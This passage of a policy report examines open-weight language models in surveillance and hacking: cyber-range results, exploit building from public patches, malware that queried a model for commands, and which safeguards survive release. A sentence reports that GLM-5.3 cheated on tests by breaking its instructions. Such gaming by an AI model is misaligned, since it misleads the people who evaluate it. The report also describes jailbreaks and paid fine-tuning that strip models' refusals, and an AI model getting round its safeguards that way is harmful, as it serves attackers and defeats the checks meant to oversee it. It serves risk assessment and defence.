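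Language models make the first objection stronger. A list of fingerprints finds only copies of images already catalogued, while a model can look for anything its instructions describe, including criticism of a government. A model also makes more kinds of mistakes. If people in Europe sent ten billion messages a day and the model wrongly reported one in 10,000, it would produce a million false reports daily.

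Supporters reply that encryption leaves police with few ways to find children who are being abused. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2022 that better design could address many of the objections. For example, a phone could accept only fingerprints that child protection groups in several countries had independently approved. That would make it harder for one government to secretly add a political image. This safeguard would be less effective for a model that looks for new images or suspicious conversations, because nobody can read its weights and confirm everything it will report.

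The European debate was largely about this wider kind of scanning. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order services, including encrypted ones, to look for known and new abuse images and for attempts to groom children. The European Parliament said in November 2023 that such orders shouldn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages. National governments argued for two more years, and in November 2025 agreed on a version that dropped compulsory scanning but let companies continue to scan voluntarily.

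### Are local models needed for surveillance?

Hosted models can do almost everything described here. The cheapest immediate service in the cost comparison was a closed one, and the strongest results on anonymous writers came from hosted models. Their safeguards don't always prevent surveillance, as when Claude named ten people for police control. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Copilot about military uses without trying to get around its safeguards, and it suggested monitoring private communications indiscriminately. The researchers called that conversation "a dud", though, and Copilot's ideas about surveillance were of little practical use.

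Open weights probably did not make mass reading possible, but they may make the practice harder to discover and stop. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the "Peer Review" surveillance tool and warn the public, but it couldn't switch off the Llama model in the tool. For an agency whose government has lawful access to closed models on its own networks, open weights may add little. They matter more to a small vendor, a sanctioned government or a police force that the main AI companies would refuse to serve.

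### Local models as protection

Local models can also protect people from surveillance. Someone who asks a model on their own laptop about an illness, a union campaign or a leaked document leaves no record with an AI company. The 2025 court order that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations couldn't affect conversations that never reached the company. Police who seize the laptop may still find saved chats.

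Running a model locally protects the privacy of whoever controls it. On an employer's server, that is the employer. If a police force runs a local model, this protects the privacy of the police but not of the people in their files.

Writers can use the same models to make themselves harder to identify. Staab and colleagues later found that a model can rewrite text to remove clues about its author while keeping most of the meaning. With a local model, the author needn't show the original to anyone. Lermen and colleagues caution that some clues survive rewriting. Rewriting also doesn't help with posts the author has already published, which others may have copied.

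## How far do open models automate reconnaissance and intrusion?

Attackers planning a break-in, like agencies watching a population, read large amounts of text, connect scattered details and decide which people or machines deserve attention. In an attack, this work is called reconnaissance. Open-weight models can do much of it inside a simulated company network, and in late 2026 one of them sometimes completed the whole intrusion without help. There is much less evidence about real attacks, and very little about how well models do reconnaissance before a break-in.

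### The stages of an intrusion

Security companies divide an intrusion into stages, though they draw the lines differently. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by an American consultancy, uses seven. Applied to the contract company, they look like this:

| Stage | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the company from outside | Who works there, which systems face the internet, which software versions they run |
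| Initial access | Gets into one account or machine | Which person or system offers the easiest way in |
| Foothold | Makes sure of being able to return | What security software is watching that machine |
| Credential access | Collects passwords and keys | Where the company keeps them |
| Privilege escalation | Gains an administrator's powers | Which accounts and programs have those powers |
| Lateral movement | Moves to other machines | Which machines exist and which accounts open them |
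| Objective | Takes control of the network or its data | Where the contracts are |

The attacker therefore does reconnaissance both before and after getting in. From outside, the attacker might read the lawyers' professional profiles, look for job advertisements that mention the company's software, and check which of its servers can be reached from the internet. Much of this information is public, and the attacker may be able to collect it without touching the company's systems, so the company has little chance of noticing. Once inside, the attacker has to probe the machines to learn what is on the network, which can leave traces in the company's logs. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Anthropic used to classify its banned accounts, calls this second kind of reconnaissance "discovery".

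An AI agent can work through the later stages of an intrusion by itself, choosing each command based on the result of the last one. For decades, ordinary scanning programs have collected lists of machines and accounts. A model can also interpret results that no programmer planned for and change its approach.

### Open models in July 2026

The most systematic measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They use short tasks, each testing one skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to link many steps into an attack.

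AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the eight hardest typically need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

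The range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been among the best at hacking.

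AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. The leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts less weight on the range results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

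CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, though it used a different method, which statistically estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Newer closed models were well ahead. On difficult puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems, GLM-5.2 solved 39% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on data-centre chips in the cloud, as an attacker with enough money could.

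Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, got further in a joint test by CAISI and AISI (CAISI, 2026). On average, it reached step 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

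Kimi K3 did less well at building exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make software do something its makers never intended. The test, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch, so it does not have to discover the flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It built no exploits that let an attacker run any code they like, the most serious result, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the American models, so the scores reflect those models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

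Open models were also cheaper. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts would be less useful against a real company, which might notice the first failure and close the hole, than on a range, where each attempt begins with a fresh copy of the network. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into could try about 71 different ones for the same money.

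### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that, according to Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai thought the results serious enough to delay publishing the weights by two weeks.

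Outside tests broadly supported the claim. On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Later that month, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported Anthropic's finding that the model could build complete exploits by itself and had weak safeguards. Anthropic had described that ability as new when it announced Claude Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) for GLM-5.3 and 56 of 410 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

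Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so tests by others are also useful. Irregular, a security company, also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in separate tests. Such cheating makes scores across the field harder to interpret, because a model that finds the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. However, a willingness to ignore rules is unlikely to hinder a model in a real attack.

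Estimates of the gap also depend on who measures it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of hacking ability. AISI used different tests and estimated an overlapping range of four to seven months.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on harder networks

"The Last Ones" had become too easy a test to distinguish between the strongest models, so AISI built three new ranges with better security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's newest open model with an Anthropic model released in June and available only under tight restrictions. The results in the table come from Martin (2026), *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, and Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi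 K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

| Range | Network and starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company with antivirus on every machine; starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Similar network with updated machines; starts outside, with one vulnerable website exposed | Finished 1 of 10 | Never finished; best attempt reached step 21 |
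| Zero Energy | Well-secured network with no known weakness | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two successes with about 3% to 56%. But even one success shows that a model anyone can download is able to finish such an attack, including one that begins outside the network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to alter it or trick it into helping. Mythos 5 was tested with its safeguards switched off.

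Each successful attack cost about $42 in model fees, not counting failed attempts. If a failed attempt on the first range costs as much as a successful one, an attacker would spend about $42 ÷ 0.3 = $140 per success. The true figure could be higher because a stuck model may keep running until it uses up its token budget. Either way, the fees are far lower than a human expert's wages.

Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which fits AISI's July estimate. The lag has stayed roughly the same while open models and the models they trail have both become much more capable. Kimi K3 looked so far behind in July because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought unusually large improvements in April, and open models had not yet had time to catch up. A steady lag gives defenders some idea of when an ability will reach open models, but the size of the next improvement can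 still surprise them.

Closed models have since improved. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

### Turning a security fix into an attack

Both Doing Life ranges contained a path planted for the attacker to find. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested an open model against software with nothing planted in it, the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users.

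The test relied on the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Firefox has this gap because it is open source, and its repaired code is often public before the updated browser reaches users. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack people who are still waiting for the update. Few attackers could do this in the past because turning a fix into an attack took a skilled person a long time.

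*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built exploits for Firefox. For each Firefox version, the researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only information that was public when the version came out. The model had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) calls the results one-click exploits because the victim only has to open the page.

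GLM-5.3 had to do more than read the published repairs. In one attempt, it used a repaired memory bug to gain control of some of the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file. It studied the resulting crashes, dropped approaches that didn't work and added further stages until the attack succeeded. Every attack on the most recent versions also depended on a second flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder in future.

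Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. Much of that went to early tests and to building a realistic copy of the browser's environment. A criminal would have to repeat some of this preparation or buy it from somebody who had done it, but only once, and could then attack each new version for far less.

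The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, without success. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might have worked. They didn't test open models on programs whose source code is secret. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a closed model, Mythos Preview, has already built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not available.

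The contract company would be at risk if one of its lawyers opened the attacker's page in an out-of-date browser. The attacker could then read files and steal the cookies that keep the lawyer logged in to other services, perhaps including the contract store. The attacker would first have to know that the lawyers use Firefox and persuade one of them to visit the page. Epoch didn't test either step. Anthropic notes that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection all take time and resources in a real campaign, although building the exploit used to be the hardest part.

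### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests begin after the attacker has found a target. "The Last Ones" and the basic version of Doing Life start inside the network. Doing Life Advanced starts outside, but it gives the model one website known to be exposed. The model never has to choose a company, learn who works there or search for a forgotten server. The results are therefore very little evidence of how well models do reconnaissance from outside.

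The closest evidence on outside reconnaissance comes from the experiments on anonymous writers, in which AI agents connected scattered public details to real people for a few dollars per person. Language models are good at reading public text and drawing inferences from it, so this stage may be one of the easier ones to automate. This is a guess, because the experiments used hosted models and did not involve selecting targets for an attack.

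The ranges require reconnaissance inside the network, because a model can't attack a machine it hasn't found. But the published results give a single count of steps, without separating those that gather information from those that use it. A model could be excellent at mapping a network but fail at the first difficult exploit, or be better at exploits than at mapping, and the count wouldn't show which.

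None of the ranges had anyone defending it, so a model could set off any number of security alerts without penalty. Defenders could stop many attacks even if they missed most of what the model did. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, only 0.95²³, or about 31%, of otherwise successful attacks would get through all 23 steps of Doing Life, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's three successes in ten would become about one in eleven. Real alerts aren't spread so evenly, and a company with nobody reading its alerts at night may be no better defended than the ranges. AISI likewise says that results from the two Doing Life ranges don't show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

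Other omissions make the models look weaker than they might be in practice. Each had to complete the attack alone, whereas a criminal could step in whenever the model stalled and let it continue from there. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models in its July tests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts, rather than documents, semi-autonomous attacks of this sort, in which one person manages a team of agents through the stages of a break-in and checks on them occasionally. He thinks no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so a private model that helps with many tasks could change it more than one that excels at building exploits.

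### Malware that asked a model for commands

The clearest field case is LAMEHUG, a program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025. Attackers posing as a ministry official had emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies. Once a victim opened the attachment, the program sent short written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. Some commands gathered information about the computer and its network, and others collected documents. CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

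LAMEHUG is a confirmed case of attackers using an open model for reconnaissance inside a victim's network. The use was unsophisticated, since the attackers fixed the requests in advance and an ordinary script could have contained the same commands. Generating the commands with a model may have helped the program avoid antivirus software that looks for known commands, but the model didn't choose the victims, find a way in or decide what to do next. Today's agents can do considerably more than that in test networks.

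The attackers also did not run the model themselves. LAMEHUG sent its requests through Hugging Face to a hosted copy, because a model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, far too much for an email attachment. A company hosting the model could in principle have read and blocked those requests. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers use open models, but it does not show that they do so unobserved.

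A second program, which seemed to fill that gap a month later, was a research experiment. The security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware, which it named PromptLock, that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. The model wrote scripts that listed a target's files, chose some to copy and encrypted them. ESET was right about the model and what the program could do, but researchers at New York University had built it, and no criminal had used it in an attack.

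### Attacks reported in 2026

As of 2026, the best evidence that attackers want open models comes from Symantec and Sysdig, which captured instructions for hacking agents on decoy model servers. Sysdig's visitor, however, attacked only practice machines. Neither company would have seen the instructions if the same people had run a model on their own hardware.

For larger campaigns, the reports often don't establish which kind of model the attackers used. Amazon reported in February that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Such services can host open models as well as closed ones, so this doesn't show which kind the attacker used. The case is one of the few to involve reconnaissance from outside, as the attacker looked for devices with exposed management pages and weak passwords. Booz Allen mentions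 reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August, but doesn't name a model. Chinese attackers don't necessarily use Chinese open models, since the state-sponsored group GTG-1002 used Claude.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers were worried about what criminals might do with GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much to run as closed models of similar ability. Their worry was reasonable given the test results, but it isn't evidence of an actual attack.

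The best-documented intrusions involving AI agents all used closed models, partly because closed models were more capable at the time and partly because their developers had logs to publish. These intrusions include GTG-1002's campaign, the ShinyHunters data theft, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco takes this point from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert returned to the question at the end of the month, after a wave of newly disclosed flaws, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

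The lack of public reports is weaker evidence if investigators often miss an attacker's use of a model. They could detect it in LAMEHUG because the malware contained its prompts and the model's address, but an attacker who sends a victim only finished commands leaves no such trace. Investigations can also take longer than a month, and many victims never publish what they learn.

If a serious attack using GLM-5.3 had a 5% chance of being publicly linked to the model, ten such attacks would all go unattributed about 60% of the time. A lack of public attributions would therefore be weak evidence that those attacks had not happened. It would be good evidence against a hundred attacks, which would all go unattributed only 0.6% of the time. But if the chance of attribution were only 1%, even a hundred attacks would all go unattributed 37% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance, and it is probably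 lowest for careful attackers who run the model themselves.

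## Which protections still work once weights are public?

An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own machine gets only the weights, including whatever the developer trained into them. A protection therefore still works after release only if it is part of the weights or took effect before anyone could download them. Most safeguards around hosted models meet neither condition.

In June 2026 the US government relied on a developer's ability to withdraw a hosted model. It had Anthropic suspend two, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was but complied within hours, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. About two weeks later the government let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the meantime Z.ai had published GLM-5.2, and no such order could have deleted the copies people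 had already downloaded.

Filters still have some use. Developers often publish a guard model alongside the main one to screen prompts and replies. Tse and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can switch it off, but that it helps prevent accidents and deters unskilled users. The contract company could run a guard model between its lawyers and the main model. The engineer who controls the server could easily remove it, but the lawyers couldn't.

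### Removing refusals

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training. GLM-5.3 refuses more than 90% of direct, clearly harmful requests. But in simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Someone with the weights can also permanently remove a model's refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 in computing and estimated that a practised team would need $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests and did no worse than the original on science questions. Refusal is a learned response to certain requests, and the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights.

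Only one person has to alter a model for many others to use the altered copy. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. If 10,000 people download a copy that cost $4,400 to make, the cost comes to 44 cents per download. Tse and colleagues therefore think developers should consider how attackers of different skill levels depend on one another, since an ordinary user who couldn't alter a model can download one that a professional team has altered.

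An independent test of another model supports the same conclusion. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model gave harmful help in 0.3% of cases when asked directly and in up to 99.4% with a simple bypass. Even the low figure depends on how the requests are worded, since the same model refused none of the hacking tasks in AISI's simulated networks.

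Developers differ in how much effort they put into refusals. The research group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's tasks in offensive hacking and risky biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. More effort would help on hosted copies and against casual users, but CAISI points out that people who host a model themselves can get around even robust safeguards.

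Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can cause this. If the contract company trains its assistant on legal jargon, it should retest the refusals afterwards.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill at all, by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. Removing a model's refusals only exposes skills it already has. To add a missing skill, an attacker has to find the material, which may be scarce, and then train the model on it.

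In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from training text and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what was left. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. To test this protection, the researchers then acted as attackers and trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this attack as models given safeguards only after their original training, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks.

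A filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents, and the models tested were small. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much heavier filtering or could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. They also report that filtering did not work when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. It is hard to say why, because developers rarely disclose how much they removed.

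The results so far suggest that filtering training data works best for removing knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to prevent simpler tendencies such as rudeness, probably because an attacker can teach those with a few examples. Hacking is a difficult case because the same knowledge helps people attack software and repair it. A filter that removed every bug report and security patch might produce a model that writes unsafe code.

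### What Moonshot's filter achieved

Moonshot tried a narrower filter on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model had become better at exploiting software flaws as the company expanded its later training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the mid-training text and security tasks in the later training exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming material.

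Moonshot then compared the released version with an unfiltered one on its own test, in which a model must build working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filter therefore removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain that the unfiltered version made over Kimi K3.

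The drop looks a little larger for single attempts. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in three would be

1 − (1 − *p*)³,

which gives a *p* of about 54% without the filter and 43% with it. An attacker would then need about 28% more attempts for each success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but for an attacker who can rerun a model cheaply it is a small obstacle.

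AISI's later tests suggest the same. The released model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated company networks, and a model that can sometimes complete an entire intrusion by itself still has most of the skill that the filter was meant to reduce. The tests don't measure the filter's effect, because AISI had no unfiltered version to compare, and an unfiltered model might have done much better.

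Moonshot's result also provides little evidence about filtering from the start of training, as in *Deep Ignorance*, because K3.1 Pro appears to be built on the same base as Kimi K3, which had already learned from whatever security material was in its original training text. The comparison also doesn't show how much further training it would take to restore the lost points, and security exercises to train on are much easier to find than material on biological weapons.

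Moonshot says it aims not to "release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the acceptable level of hacking skill rises whenever a closed model improves. The rule also doesn't account for who can use the closed models. Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on GLM-5.3 describes Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. For an attacker without that access, the relevant comparison is between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5 with its safeguards.

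### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training. They repeatedly fine-tuned a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, measured how well that worked, and adjusted the original weights to make the next attack less effective. After many rounds, removing the safeguards should take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few hours of work.

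So far, determined attackers have usually defeated such defences. Unlearning methods, for example, are meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than erase it, and that in some cases fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that some seemingly durable defences failed after small changes to the attack, so a developer can easily overestimate its safeguards.

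Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing one expensive. How expensive it needs to be depends on who might pay. A cost of $100,000 would stop most individuals from altering a model themselves, but it wouldn't protect anyone if one well-funded group paid it and published the altered model.

Two other ideas are at an early stage. A developer could train a model so that certain skills sit in a separate block of weights, then leave that block out of the release. This resembles data filtering, except that the developer can keep the full model for vetted users. Researchers have shown this technique only at small scale. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips with a key. Nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model, and a model that needs its developer's key to run would no longer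 be open-weight in the usual sense.

### Testing the worst version first

If attackers are likely to alter a model, the developer needs to know how dangerous the altered version would be. Ordinary tests of the finished model don't show this, because the model may refuse to attempt dangerous tasks.

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. On questions about laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, according to Zhang. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release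 might add to what open models could do in biology, but only slightly, and went ahead.

That argument relied on marginal risk, which depends on what a developer compares its model with. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the one before. Each would look acceptable alone, but together they would raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ − 1). Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also periodically review the total increase.

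Newer results make worst-case tests more important. A 2025 study cited by Tse and colleagues found that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one stripped of them widens as models get larger. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, in effect ran such a test on GLM-5.3 a month after the weights were public, too late to affect the release. Z.ai had done its own safety evaluations before the release.

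Tests are also becoming less able to rule out dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer can respond to that kind of doubt by monitoring a hosted model more closely, but before releasing an open model it has to decide whether it can accept the doubt permanently.

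Zhang adds that many tests don't specify the attacker they are meant to imitate. A result might hold against one person with a month and a small budget but not against a trained team with a laboratory. Zhang proposes that developers state in advance the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For an open model, these descriptions have to cover people who will attack it years later with better tools.

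### Z.ai's two-week delay

Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners tried the model first in controlled settings, then Z.ai opened hosted access more widely and finally published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

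During such a delay, partners can look for flaws in important software before attackers have the same tool, and the developer can still change its mind. The first benefit depends on how long the delay lasts. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, and its partners had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Two weeks may be enough to find many flaws, but it gives software makers little time to fix them and users little time to install the fixes.

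It is also unclear how the delay affected the model's safeguards. Z.ai said it was using the time to test and strengthen them, but a month later Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 had come out "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that both could be true, since Z.ai may have strengthened refusals that people could then remove. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after publication. It also kept little legal control, because it released the weights under the MIT licence, which prohibits no particular uses.

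### Stricter thresholds for open weights

Z.ai also helped write the most detailed public proposal for deciding when a developer should publish weights, the framework by Tse and colleagues. Many AI companies' policies already require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues argue that this level should be lower for open models, because the developer can't monitor or restrict them after release.

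Under the framework, the danger of a release depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what the most capable altered version could do. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds society's ability to withstand the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

The result places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer may do |
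|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even for altered versions without refusals | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and by hosting sites | Release in stages, to approved users, or as a hosted service while it considers publishing |
| Red | The model crosses a line set for areas such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone release |

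The green zone sets a demanding standard because it covers altered copies like those of GLM-5.3 that appeared within days. The yellow zone is harder to apply to a release that ends with full publication. If a model is tolerable only while access is limited, publishing the weights removes that limit. Before publishing, the developer would need evidence that the risk had fallen, perhaps because software makers had fixed the flaws the model could find.

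The fourth factor has a similar problem. Under the framework, the same model may be acceptable in one society and not in another, depending on their defences. But publishing the weights online exposes all of them at once, including hospitals and small towns with no security staff. A cautious developer would therefore have to consider the places least able to cope.

Tse and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and instead ask developers to make an overall judgement. Their example of staged release is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework. The framework is voluntary, and it gives outsiders no way to overrule a developer that puts its model in the wrong zone. Critics can still use it as a published standard for judging Z.ai's next release.

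### Repositories, cloud companies and chips

After release, other companies still control some of what people need to use a model.

| Control point | What it can do | Whom it can stop | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories such as Hugging Face and ModelScope | Remove files, require approval for downloads, look for dangerous altered versions | People who haven't yet downloaded the model and rely on well-known sites | Anyone with a copy, and people who share files elsewhere |
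| Companies that host open models | Filter requests, keep logs, ban customers | Customers who lack the hardware or skill to run the model | Customers who move to another host or run it themselves |
| Companies that rent out computers | Check customers' identity, refuse suspicious ones | People who need data-centre chips and can't buy them | Customers with a plausible business, stolen accounts or their own chips |
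| Governments that control chip exports | Limit the supply of advanced chips to particular countries | Developers and large users in those countries | Criminals elsewhere, and anyone using a small model |

Repositories can act fastest, and Tse and colleagues see them as one of the main places where oversight can still happen. But the terms attached to a model often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy, and a repository has to find that copy before it can remove it. Signatures help users confirm that they have the original, but they don't stop people from deliberately using an altered copy.

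Chips matter more for the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, so most people who want to run it have to rent. Yet the amounts involved are small. Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours to remove the model's refusals, which would keep a rented server with eight chips busy for

2,200 ÷ 8 = 275 hours,

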